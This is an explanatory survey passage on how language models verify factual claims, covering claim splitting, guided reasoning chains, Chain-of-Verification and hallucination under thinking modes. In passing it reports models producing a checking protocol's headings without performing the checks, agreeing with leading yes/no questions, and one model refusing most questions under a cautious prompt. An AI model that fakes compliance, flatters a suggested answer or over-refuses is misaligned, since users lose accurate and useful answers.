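One remedy is to make each partial check more lenient. Oomen and colleagues do this for parts that can be checked directly against the source, using two small verifiers and rejecting a part only if both reject it. If each verifier has the accuracy assumed above and their errors are independent, the pair accepts 99.75% of true parts but catches only 72% of false ones. Balanced accuracy falls from 90% to 86% on single parts but rises from 83% to 86% on five-part claims. The best verifier for single parts is therefore not always the best one for the all-must-hold rule.

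Hu and colleagues' results show a similar pattern under the softer harmonic mean. With GPT-4o-mini judging political claims, recall for supported claims fell as the number of parts grew:

| Average number of parts | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no split) | 65% | 39% |
| 2.0 | 56% | 42% |
| 2.9 | 42% | 44% |
| 4.0 | 35% | 47% |

Compounding errors may not explain all of this, because each row used a different splitting prompt and each part had its own search. With MiniCheck as the verifier, recall on the same claims was 53% both without splitting and with 4.0 parts.

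### When errors are correlated

The verifier's mistakes may not be independent. For example, if it misreads a source, it may get several parts wrong at once. In the extreme case, it wrongly rejects all the true parts in 5% of claims and none in the rest. A wholly true five-part claim then passes 95% of the time, instead of the 77% expected with independent mistakes.

The result for a claim with one false part depends on what happens in those 5% of cases. If the verifier is too strict, it also rejects the false part, so the claim fails 85% of the time and balanced accuracy is 90%. If it instead accepts the false part and rejects the true ones, the claim fails 90% of the time, partly for the wrong reason, and balanced accuracy is 92.5%. Either way, a whole-claim check would have to score well above 83% to do better.

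Correlated errors make a false claim harder to catch when several of its parts are false. If two of five parts are false, independent checks reject the claim 98% of the time, because catching either false part is enough. If the verifier always catches both or misses both, the rate falls to between 85% and 90%.

The truth of the parts is correlated too. In the WiCE development data, the evidence supports 55.8% of the parts and 33.0% of the claims, with an average of 3.0 parts per claim. If every claim had three independent parts, only about 17% would be fully supported. These figures show that treating parts as independent can be badly wrong, but they don't measure how often a verifier's errors coincide, because Kamoi and colleagues derived the claim labels from the part labels.

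### Claims that mean more than their parts

Even correct partial verdicts may not determine the verdict on the whole claim. Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022) tested this on 50 PolitiFact claims in *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*. They used yes-or-no questions that people had written and answered from the fact-checkers' explanations, and converted the share of "yes" answers into one of PolitiFact's six ratings. For example, a share from one half up to two thirds became Half True.

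The result matched PolitiFact's rating for 29% of the claims, compared with 23% for always choosing the most common rating. On average, it was off by about one step on the rating scale. Removing irrelevant questions by hand raised the match rate to 45%.

Chen and colleagues found that some questions matter more than others, and that a "yes" can occasionally count against a claim. In one example, a claim about how the stock market reacted to three presidents' elections had two "yes" and two "no" answers, which gave a verdict of Half True. PolitiFact rated the claim one step lower.

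A claim can also be half true when every stated fact is correct. Joe Biden once cited statistics that were individually accurate but came from different periods and were not directly comparable, and PolitiFact rated the claim Half True. Checking only the individual figures would have led to a rating of True. "Half true" can therefore describe a misleading comparison as well as a mixture of true and false parts. In WiCE, "partially supported" has a narrower meaning and applies to any claim whose parts are neither all supported nor all unsupported.

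PolitiFact also checked a Facebook post which said that Nancy Pelosi had bought Tesla shares worth $1.25 million one day before Biden ordered the whole federal fleet to go electric. The post implied insider trading, so Chen and colleagues' annotators added a question about that. The claims averaged about two literal questions and one implied question each. T5-3B, a small model by current standards, produced 74% of the literal questions but only 18% of the implied ones. When it also had the fact-checker's explanation, these figures rose to 95% and 50%. A system would therefore often need to find background information before it could identify which parts to check.

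The order of events can also change the meaning. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite summaries of books and television episodes, keeping the events but changing their order. In one example, Mike's violence came before his breakup with Amy and her outing with John. The altered version put the outing first, so the outing seemed to have provoked the violence.

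If the parts are only "Mike was violent" and "Amy went out with John", both versions get two verdicts of true. Any rule that uses only these verdicts must give both versions the same result, however accurate the verifier is.

Zheng and colleagues measured how well different methods separated the correct summaries from the altered ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. FActScore, which checks each fact separately, scored 50.45 with GPT-4o-mini. The same model scored 64.23 when it judged the whole text, so seeing the order helped, but the score was still far from perfect. Their method, DoveScore, also checks the order of events and did more than 8% better than the earlier methods that split the text.

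However, checking the order of events can't establish that one caused another. For the claim about the senator and the sponsor's donation, the decomposer would have to add "The donation influenced her vote" as a separate part. Checking that part requires evidence about her motives, which the donation record and the vote don't provide.

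## Working through the steps in a single response

A system can give splitting, searching, judging and combining to separate components, but a model can also do all of them in one response. It then writes its steps and its verdict as one continuous text, and each token depends on everything before it. The chance of a given verdict is

P(verdict | claim, evidence) = Σₜ P(t | claim, evidence) × P(verdict | claim, evidence, t)

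where the sum runs over every reasoning trace t that the model might write. The first factor is how likely the model is to write that trace, and the second is how likely the trace is to end in that verdict.

Suppose a model is verifying the claim that Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes in physics. It checks each prize's field in 70% of its traces and rejects the claim in 95% of those, but it rejects the claim in only 10% of the traces that skip the fields. It therefore catches the error 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 69.5% of the time. If it always rejected the claim after checking the fields, this rate would rise only to 73%. If it instead checked the fields in 95% of traces, the rate would rise to about 91%. A guided chain is meant to produce the second improvement by making the model less likely to skip part of the claim.

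An invented fact can carry forward in the same way. Once the model has written "both prizes were in physics", it is continuing a text that already confirms the claim. The passage is still in its context, so it may detect the conflict, but nothing requires it to check the passage again.

### How invented facts affect the answer

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, measured this by having Gemini 2.5 Flash answer factual questions 100 times each from memory, with its reasoning mode on. They then extracted the facts from each reasoning trace and checked them using the same model with web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, 41.4% of the traces with only correct facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, which uses simple question templates, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

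Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question. Traces with false facts still ended in wrong answers more often, but the difference was smaller. This doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because the same confusion in the model could produce both.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the content of a trace matters. The researchers removed any statement that gave away the answer, then showed the model the remaining facts with reasoning switched off. It found correct answers more often than when it received meaningless text of the same length.

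But meaningless text also helped. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had found almost no benefit from rows of dots, so models trained to reason may have learned to use the extra computation. A checker's verdicts can therefore improve for reasons that have little to do with the explanation it writes.

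### The two faults that HiSS addressed

*Towards LLM-based Fact Verification on News Claims* (Zhang and Gao, 2023) is an early study of this problem in fact-checking. Zhang and Gao tested text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, on two sets of real claims. RAWFC has 200 test claims with three labels, based on articles by the fact-checking site Snopes. LIAR has 1,251 test claims with PolitiFact's six ratings.

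A free chain of thought did worse than asking for the label alone, and Zhang and Gao identified two common faults in the reasoning, omission and invention. For a claim that Donald Trump had said he loves war, "including with nukes", the chain never examined the part about nuclear weapons. It also referred to war-loving speeches without any specific evidence.

Their method, HiSS (hierarchical step-by-step prompting), prescribes the steps through four worked examples:

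1. The model splits the claim into sub-claims that cover everything it states explicitly.
2. For the first sub-claim, it writes a question, which may concern something the claim only implies.
3. It states whether it is confident of the answer. If so, it answers from memory. If not, the system pauses the model, searches Google and inserts the top result, leaving out fact-checking sites.
4. It continues with further questions and sub-claims, each time with the earlier answers in view.
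5. It chooses a label for the whole claim.

The pauses make HiSS a borderline case, but it is closer to a guided chain than to separate prompts because the model sees the claim and all its earlier text throughout.

One LIAR claim states that 57% of US federal spending goes to the military and 1% to food and agriculture. In the free chain, the model repeated both percentages as fact and labelled the claim true. With HiSS, the model checked them separately. It answered from memory that about a sixth of spending goes to defence, and a search result put food and nutrition assistance at about 5%. The model then correctly labelled the claim false.

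The F1 scores were:

| Method | RAWFC | LIAR |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 48.5% | 27.0% |
| Free chain | 44.4% | 23.7% |
| Free chain after one search for the whole claim | 49.2% | 25.4% |
| ReAct (alternates reasoning with searches) | 49.8% | 31.0% |
| HiSS | 53.9% | 37.5% |

Zhang and Gao calculated F1 from average precision and average recall rather than averaging the F1 scores of the classes. This matters on LIAR, where most of HiSS's advantage over ReAct came from precision, which was 46.8% for HiSS and 33.2% for ReAct. Average recall, which equals balanced accuracy, was 31.3% for HiSS and 29.0% for ReAct, while chance level with six labels is about 17%.

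The researchers also read 40 RAWFC examples with wrong verdicts to see how often each fault occurred:

| Fault | Free chain | ReAct | HiSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 43% | 28% | 5% |
| Omitted considerations | 60% | 53% | 13% |

HiSS improved the reasoning much more than the verdicts. Both faults became much rarer, but average recall on RAWFC rose only from 46.6% with the free chain to 54.4%. At least 82% of the failures with HiSS involved neither fault.

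Search accounts for much of the gain. Without it, HiSS scored 49.8% on RAWFC, 1.3 points above asking for the label alone. A free-form chain of thought with one search did about as well, at 49.2%, so the steps and the search worked best together. Removing the step that splits the claim lowered HiSS's score by 1.5 points, and removing only the questions lowered it by 2.9.

The model was confident about 690 of the 934 questions it wrote for RAWFC. Searching for all of them raised the score by only about a point, so its confidence was a fairly useful guide to when it needed to search.

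The free chain may have been an unusually weak baseline. Its worked examples state facts from fact-checkers' articles without showing where they came from. One example reports what a Navy spokesperson told PolitiFact. A model that imitates these examples but has no article to draw on will tend to make up similar details.

### CLATTER: a guided chain with the source in view

If the prompt includes the source, the model has less need to recall facts or search for them. Eliav and colleagues tested their guided chain, CLATTER, in this setting. The model looks for evidence in the source for each sub-claim and gives the sub-claim one of three labels. It judges the full claim to be supported only if every sub-claim is.

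The study used 500 model-written statements from each of three data sets. Half were supported and half were not, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy. ClaimVerify contains sentences from AI search engines with the sources they cited, LFQA contains sentences from long answers to questions, and TofuEval contains summaries of interviews.

The baseline prompt gave no instructions on how to check a statement. Standard models were also told to "think step by step", and reasoning models reason without being asked. The experiment therefore compares guided reasoning with unguided reasoning, and does not show whether either is better than a direct answer.

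| Data set | Four standard models: free → guided | Four reasoning models: free → guided |
|---|---|---|
| ClaimVerify | 69.3% → 74.2% | 70.9% → 76.1% |
| LFQA | 79.0% → 82.2% | 83.0% → 84.4% |
| TofuEval | 78.5% → 76.2% | 75.0% → 79.7% |
| Average gain | 1.9 points | 3.76 points |

The reasoning models were QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose average gains ranged from 5.7 points for QwQ to 1.0 for Gemini. Eliav and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gained more because their training makes them better at following structured steps.

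The TofuEval results make that explanation less certain. All four standard models did worse there with the guided chain, three by a point or less and Qwen-Plus by 7.2 points. Most of the reasoning models' gain came from QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, while the other two gained only 1.4 and 2.0 points. With free chains, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.2% and 71.2%, well below every standard model, and the guided chain brought them to about the standard models' level. Neither of those free-chain scores is possible with exactly 500 examples, so some responses were probably missing.

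In a question-based version, the model wrote questions about the claim, answered them from the claim and from the source, and compared the answers. Averaged over the three data sets, the reasoning models scored 76.3% with free chains, 78.3% with questions and 80.1% with CLATTER. But questions lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on TofuEval from 79.0% to 65.8%. The model did every step in one response, so the claim's version of a fact was in its context while it answered from the source. Separate prompts can prevent this.

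### Was splitting the cause?

To see which step helped, Eliav and colleagues added the instructions in stages and tested all eight models on 100 examples from each data set:

| Instructions | ClaimVerify | LFQA | TofuEval | Average change from free chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free chain | 71.00% | 82.62% | 68.75% | – |
| Splitting | 71.12% | 80.50% | 68.25% | −0.83 |
| Splitting and three labels | 73.12% | 79.50% | 72.25% | +0.83 |
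| Splitting, three labels and attribution | 74.50% | 83.12% | 71.62% | +2.29 |

Splitting claims did not improve average accuracy on its own. Accuracy rose only when the model also had to distinguish a contradiction from missing evidence and point to a passage. A plausible reason is that these instructions make the model return to the source, while it can split a claim without reading the source.

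The results do not show that splitting is useless, because attribution was never tested without it. Finding a passage for a narrow sub-claim may be easier than finding one for a long sentence. If so, the two steps would depend on each other. Besides attribution, the final prompt also added an instruction to check whether the sub-claims held in combination.

Splitting alone also affected the two kinds of model differently, lowering the standard models' average accuracy by 2.4 points but raising the reasoning models' by about 0.8. QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with splitting alone than with the full instructions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 3 points from splitting alone but scored 4.3 points above its free chain once attribution was included. With 100 examples per data set, each score has a wide margin of error, so these differences between models are only suggestive.

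Two of the researchers also read the reasoning of QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 on 20 examples from each of two data sets:

| What they measured | DeepSeek-R1: free → guided | QwQ: free → guided |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-claims per claim | 1.55 → 2.97 | 1.67 → 2.95 |
| Splits that covered the whole claim | 90% → 92% | 92% → 95% |
| Sub-claims with correct attribution | 72% → 97% | 68% → 98% |
| Sub-claims with the correct label | 85% → 90% | 90% → 99% |

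The free chains already covered nearly everything in the claim, so omission was much less of a problem than in the GPT-3.5 chains of 2023. Attribution changed most. Part of that change came from the models following instructions, because the measure counted a missing passage as an error and only the guided prompt asked for one. But the sub-claim labels improved too, which suggests that looking for passages helped the models judge the sub-claims.

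The instruction to check combinations was meant for cases in which every part of a claim is true but the whole is false. For example, a source might describe a Swedish footballer named Ann Jansson and a different Ann Jansson who won a medal in race walking. A claim that the footballer won the medal splits into two statements that each seem supported. In the responses that Eliav and colleagues read, models checked combinations but never found such a contradiction.

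### Following the steps in form only

A model can also produce the headings of a procedure without carrying out its steps. In *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints*, Yin (2026) gave models reports with flawed conclusions and a seven-step protocol for checking them. One report claimed very high user satisfaction based on a survey that only 0.32% of users had answered.

For the four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, all 60 responses under the protocol contained the section headings that Yin looked for. The models carried out a diagnostic check in only one of them, the same number as with an ordinary prompt. The criterion was strict, and some responses that failed it still contained useful criticisms. The test also used only three tasks and relied on AI raters. Still, it shows why a guided chain should ask for something that others can verify, such as an exact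 quotation from the source, since a heading such as "Audit" can appear above any text.

More detailed instructions can also make a checker stricter without making it more accurate. *Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 paper on scientific fact-checking, compared two prompts and found that detailed instructions raised the share of false claims that GPT-5 marked incorrect from 32.5% to 74.6% when it had the full scientific study. Every claim in the data was false, so a program that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 100%. Recall rose sharply, but we don't know how many true claims GPT-5 would reject under the detailed instructions.

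Training on written rationales can also shape the steps. Rao and colleagues found that without this training, free-form chain-of-thought reasoning made a one-billion-parameter model less accurate. With it, the model became a competitive verifier.

### Direct answers that contain reasoning

Measuring how much a chain of thought helps requires comparing it with a direct answer, but models often reason even when the prompt asks them not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to prevent this (*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, 2026).

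The researchers tested two kinds of direct answer. For "requested" answers, the prompt asked for the answer alone. For "forced" answers, the researchers wrote the start of the answer and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens. On numeric questions from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Qwen4-Max was 2.7 points more accurate with chain-of-thought than with requested answers, and 16.0 points more accurate than with forced answers. Although the model's reasoning mode was off, 79% of its requested answers exceeded 16 tokens, and many long answers contained reasoning.

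If long answers score like chain-of-thought and short ones like forced answers, then

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

where w is the share of requested answers that are long. For Qwen4-Max this gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The correction failed on HotpotQA, where answers are often long names and chain-of-thought added little anyway.

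HiSS probably avoided this problem, because its label-only prompt contained four examples answered with only a label. Ariel and colleagues found that five such examples cut the share of long answers to school maths problems from 43.7% to 4.0%. The problem is a greater concern for newer tests, because three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models.

### Thinking modes and abstention

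Some models have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off, so researchers can compare the same model with and without a free chain. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) did this in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, using 800 questions from SimpleQA, a larger set from which SimpleQA-Verified was drawn. The models had no documents or search tools. A verifier without evidence has to recall facts in the same way, though the models here were answering questions rather than verifying claims.

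They defined the hallucination rate as the share of all questions that a model answered incorrectly. The last two columns here follow from their figures:

| Model | Thinking | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 20.1% | 24.5% | 55.4% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | on | 41.4% | 14.9% | 43.7% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | off | 12.6% | 29.1% | 58.3% | 70% |
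| Gemini 2.5 Flash | on | 22.4% | 48.1% | 29.5% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | off | 23.0% | 37.5% | 39.5% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | on | 25.9% | 46.3% | 27.8% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 19.1% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 3.3% | 30.0% | 66.7% | 90% |

The effects differ so much because the hallucination rate combines two things:

hallucination rate = share of questions answered × share of those answers that are wrong

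With thinking on, GPT-5 answered more questions and got a much larger share of them right, so its hallucination rate fell from 24.5% to 14.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also answered many more questions, but its answers were hardly more reliable, so its rate rose from 29.1% to 48.1%. Qwen3-8B gave no more correct answers with thinking on, but it hallucinated far less, mainly because it abstained more often.

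Differences between the prompts affect some of these comparisons. Zhao and colleagues asked most models to answer only when sure, but left this instruction out for Claude Sonnet 4 because it made the model refuse over 80% of questions. They also told Claude to use all of its thinking tokens when thinking was on, which could partly explain its rise in hallucination.

The choice of denominator can reverse the result. On FRAMES, a set of questions that combine several facts, thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy from 14.6% to 64.9%. The share of all questions it answered incorrectly rose from 10.4% to 15.4%, but the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 42% to 19%.

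Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a current benchmark of factual recall, uses a third definition, which divides incorrect answers by all responses that are not correct, including abstentions. By that definition, GPT-5's rate on FRAMES would rise from about 12% to 44%, because thinking left far fewer questions on which it could abstain. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon with the lowest rate, at 4%, and Claude Fable 5.2 with the highest accuracy, at 79%. The small model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, so a low rate on this measure does not require broad knowledge.

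### When more thinking stops helping

Zhao and colleagues varied how much 14 models thought, rather than whether they thought at all, and found no consistent improvement in accuracy for most of them. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's hallucination rate rose by 25 percentage points from low to high effort. In 95% of the new errors, the model had abstained on those questions at low effort. Grok-3 mini hallucinated less with more effort, but in 93.1% of the cases where an error disappeared, it abstained instead of answering correctly.

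In some longer traces, a model becomes more confident in a guess as it reasons. In one, gpt-oss-20b first suggests that a researcher received an award "maybe in 2005". It then adds invented supporting details and ends up "fairly sure" of the year, which is wrong. The model carries an invented fact forward several times in one response.

There is also a mathematical limit. Let A be the correct answer to a question c, p̂ the trained model and R̂ its final answer. If the model uses no outside source, then

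I(A; R̂ | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c)

where I measures how much information one quantity carries about another. Reasoning can bring out information that the model already has, but it cannot add any. If there are m equally likely answers, the chance of an error is at least

1 − (I(A; p̂ | c) + log 2) / log m

If the model has learned nothing about a person's birthday, which could be any of 365 dates, this bound is 88%. A random guess would be wrong even more often, 99.7% of the time.

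The limit does not apply in the same way when the model can search or read a source. With a search tool, more thinking raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on difficult research questions from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, more thinking did not change accuracy, and the hallucination rate rose by more than 10 points.

### Newer tests of thinking

*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports that thinking has mixed effects. It compared individual answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. With Qwen3-8B, thinking corrected 11.74% of all answers but turned another 7.50% from right to wrong, so accuracy rose by about four percentage points.

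The same pattern held for Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest lost 22% of the answers it had got right without thinking, and the largest lost 10%. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. But Wang and colleagues found that the traces behind the lost answers often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "I'm getting confused", which is consistent with the model abandoning a correct answer as it reasoned.

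Thinking helps much more when the model has already learned the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not state directly, compared with 5–15% of facts they had not stored. Thinking also helped Gemini 3 Pro more with rare facts (20.1 points) than with popular ones (11.3 points).

Questions about things that do not exist test the opposite case, where there is nothing to recall. In *PhantomBench* (2026), reasoning models hallucinated more on such questions than models without reasoning. More reasoning did not make them hallucinate more, and gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low effort. This drop seems to conflict with the model's results on SimpleQA, but at medium and high effort the model often ran out of tokens before finishing, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

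*HalluWorld* (2026) includes the test closest to checking a claim against a source. When the answer followed from a careful reading of the context, thinking cut the error rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 2.8% to 1.1% and that of Claude Opus 4.6 from 3.7% to 1.7%. When the models had to work out what would happen next, thinking raised their error rates, from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus. The researchers suggest that thinking gave the models more chances to invent plausible intermediate events. Checking a claim about Curie's prizes against a passage resembles the first kind of question, while deciding whether a donation influenced a senator's vote is closer to the second.

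Thinking only partly helps models find and correct errors without a source. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into encyclopedia passages and answers to factual questions, then asked 14 models to find and correct them. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised whether a text contained an error about 84% of the time, while most scored between 50% and 70%. Models were even worse at locating the error and supplying the right fact, which a checker must do to correct a text.

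## Answering check questions in separate prompts

When a model drafts, checks and judges in a single response, its earlier mistakes remain in its context throughout. Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced in 2023, can leave the draft out of the prompt when the model answers questions about it. The method ends with a rewritten text, so researchers can measure whether readers get fewer errors, which they cannot do by testing verdicts.

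### From draft to revision

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for politicians born in New York. The model works in four steps:

1. It drafts a list that includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. It reads the request and the draft and writes check questions, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers the questions, giving Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
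4. It reads the draft again along with the questions and answers, and writes a new list without Clinton and Bloomberg.

The same model does all of this from memory. The versions of the method differ in how the model handles the third step:

| Version | What the model sees when it answers a question | Prompts needed for n questions |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | The draft, and the questions and answers so far | 3 |
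| Two-step | All the questions and the answers so far | 4 |
| Factored | Only that question | n + 3 |
| Factor-and-revise | Only that question; a further prompt then compares the answer with the draft | 2n + 3 |

With ten questions, the factored version takes 13 prompts and factor-and-revise takes 23, although many of these prompts can run at the same time. Biographies take more prompts because the model planned its questions one passage at a time.

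The model needs to see the draft again to revise it. The revision prompt introduces the check answers with the words "From another source", although the same model wrote them, and the model keeps the facts on which the draft and the check answers agree. In factor-and-revise, the model labels each fact as consistent, inconsistent or partially consistent with the check answer before revising.

This comparison fails if the question doesn't match the statement. In the paper's example, the draft dates the US annexation of Texas to 1845, the check question asks when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the difference as an inconsistency the model should detect. But both dates are right, because Texas was an independent republic in between. The revision could therefore remove a true statement.

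### Fewer errors and fewer facts

The main experiments used Llama 65B, an open model without instruction tuning, with a few worked examples in each prompt. One set of 56 questions, built from the database Wikidata, asked for people of a given profession born in a given city. A harder set of 55 used Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films. The averages per answer were:

| | Wikidata: correct | Wikidata: wrong | Share correct | Categories: correct | Categories: wrong | Share correct |
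|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% | 0.55 | 4.05 | 12% |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% | 0.30 | 1.69 | 15% |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 21% |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% | 0.52 | 1.52 | 22% |

One of these figures must be a mistake. If two-step answers on the categories had 0.50 correct entries and 0.52 wrong ones, about half would be correct, not 21%.

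On Wikidata, the two-step version removed 77% of the wrong names but also 36% of the correct ones, a loss the paper calls relatively small. The average answer shrank from about three and a half names to one, and nearly two thirds of the remaining names were still wrong.

Hiding the draft seemed to reduce copying. If the revisions only deleted names, 33% of the wrong names remained after the joint version, 27% after the factored one and 23% after the two-step one. Correct names remained at similar rates across the three versions, between 64% and 69%. However, only about 55, 44 and 38 wrong names remained across the whole test.

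For biographies, the researchers used FActScore, with an automatic checker, to measure the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. Multiplying that share by the average number of facts gives approximate counts:

| | Facts per biography | Share supported | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 16.6 | 55.9% | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 12.8 | 60.8% | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 11.7 | 63.7% | 7.5 | 4.2 |
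| Factor-and-revise | 12.3 | 71.4% | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Factor-and-revise halved the number of unsupported facts and lost only about half a supported fact per biography, while the factored version lost almost two. The explicit comparison therefore helped remove unsupported facts and keep supported ones, probably because the model no longer had to find the mismatches and rewrite the text in the same step.

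Llama 65B with factor-and-revise had a higher percentage of supported facts than ChatGPT (58.7%) or the search engine Perplexity (61.6%). But ChatGPT's and Perplexity's biographies averaged 34.7 and 40.8 facts, so they contained roughly 20 and 25 supported facts, compared with Llama's 9. Dhuliawala and colleagues argue that length doesn't explain the difference in percentages, because cutting another model's biographies to ten sentences raised its score only from 41.3% to 42.7%. This is a fair defence of the percentage as a measure of accuracy, but readers still learn less from Llama's shorter biographies.

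A score can take this into account. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the version from VeriScore, which combines precision with a form of recall. If a text has N claims, S of them supported, and a good answer should have K supported claims, then

precision = S / N

recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

and F1 combines the two in the usual way. Applied to the biographies with K = 10, this gives 70% for the draft, 69% for the factored version and 79% for factor-and-revise. With K = 43, the scores are 31%, 27% and 32%. By this measure the factored version is slightly worse than the draft, and the benefit of factor-and-revise nearly disappears if readers want a long answer.

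The factored version can also increase correct content. On 418 questions with several short answers, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year, it raised precision from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46. When a question asks for a specific name and year, the model may replace a wrong answer instead of deleting it, since a deletion would leave part of the question unanswered.

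Free-form step-by-step reasoning did not have this effect. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt for Llama 2 70B Chat raised the number of wrong Wikidata entries from 3.93 to 8.92 per answer, while correct ones rose only from 0.55 to 0.75. On biographies, the share of supported facts barely changed, from 41.3% to 41.1%. Some of the extra wrong entries may come from the scoring, because the researchers used a program to extract names from this model's responses, and it may have included names that the model mentioned only while reasoning.

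### Open questions and yes/no questions

Dhuliawala and colleagues compared open and yes/no check questions on the Wikipedia categories. In the factored version, 22% of the final entries were correct with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. In the joint version, 15% were correct with either type.

A likely reason is that a yes/no question contains the statement it is meant to test. "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" repeats the draft's error in the new prompt, and models tend to agree with what a question suggests. In the joint version, the prompt already includes the draft, so the form of the question matters less.

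The paper shows the same tendency in ChatGPT. When asked for the birth date of Fumio Kishida, a former prime minister of Japan, it correctly gave 29 July 1957. When asked whether he was born on 27 July, it answered yes. It also agreed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, then named a hospital in Washington, D.C., in the same response.

*Do I Really Know?* (2026), which trains models to check their own answers, found that rephrasing the original question favoured recall, while reversing it or asking about something the answer implies favoured precision. The choice of question can therefore affect whether a model leaves in more errors or removes more correct facts.

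### What the 17% and 70% figures measure

Dhuliawala and colleagues report that about 17% of the names in the Wikidata drafts were correct, while the model correctly answered about 70% of the check questions about individual people. Because these figures measure different things, they don't show that checking raised accuracy from 17% to 70%. If the draft wrongly lists Clinton and the model then gives her birthplace as Chicago, the check answer counts as right even though the name counts as wrong.

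Recalling a birthplace from a famous name is also probably easier than recalling names from a birthplace. *The Future of Facts* (2026) calls this kind of difference the "factual generation-verification gap" and studies it in newer models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash.

The accuracy of the final list depends on both the draft and the check. Let a be the share of draft statements that are true, q the share of true statements that survive the check, and r the share of false ones that survive. If the revision adds nothing new, then

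share true after revision = a × q / [a × q + (1 − a) × r]

A check that is right most of the time can still leave a mostly wrong list if most of the draft was wrong. Suppose a draft contains 17 correct names and 83 wrong ones, and the check gives the right verdict on 70% of each group. It keeps about 12 correct names and 25 wrong ones, so 32% of the final list is correct. This is close to the 32% and 36% that the factored and two-step versions achieved.

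### Whether the answer follows from the steps

Separate prompts may also change how faithful a model's reasoning is, meaning how well it reflects the way the model actually reached its answer. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), using a model related to Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four data sets.

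One example question is whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The model first writes sub-questions, some of which depend on the answers to others. For example, it has to establish that Scooby-Doo is a Great Dane before it can answer how big his breed is. Each sub-question gets its own prompt once the answers it depends on are available, and the model inserts its answer into the remaining sub-questions. When the model has enough information, a final prompt gives it the original question with all the sub-questions and their answers.

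The researchers compared this method with a free chain and with a guided chain, in which the model writes and answers the sub-questions in one response:

| | Free chain | Sub-questions in one response | Sub-questions in separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to an inserted mistake | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
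| Change in accuracy with a misleading hint | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Higher sensitivity means that the final answer depends more on the written steps. Using sub-questions, whether or not they were in separate prompts, accounted for most of the increase in sensitivity to inserted mistakes. Only separate prompts made the model more resistant to misleading hints, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user. A separate prompt that asks "How big is an average kangaroo pouch?" doesn't include the hint, although the hint can still influence the final step.

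Losing context reduced accuracy by about four points compared with the free chain. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, separate prompts scored 85.7%, while worked examples with no reasoning scored 88.0%.

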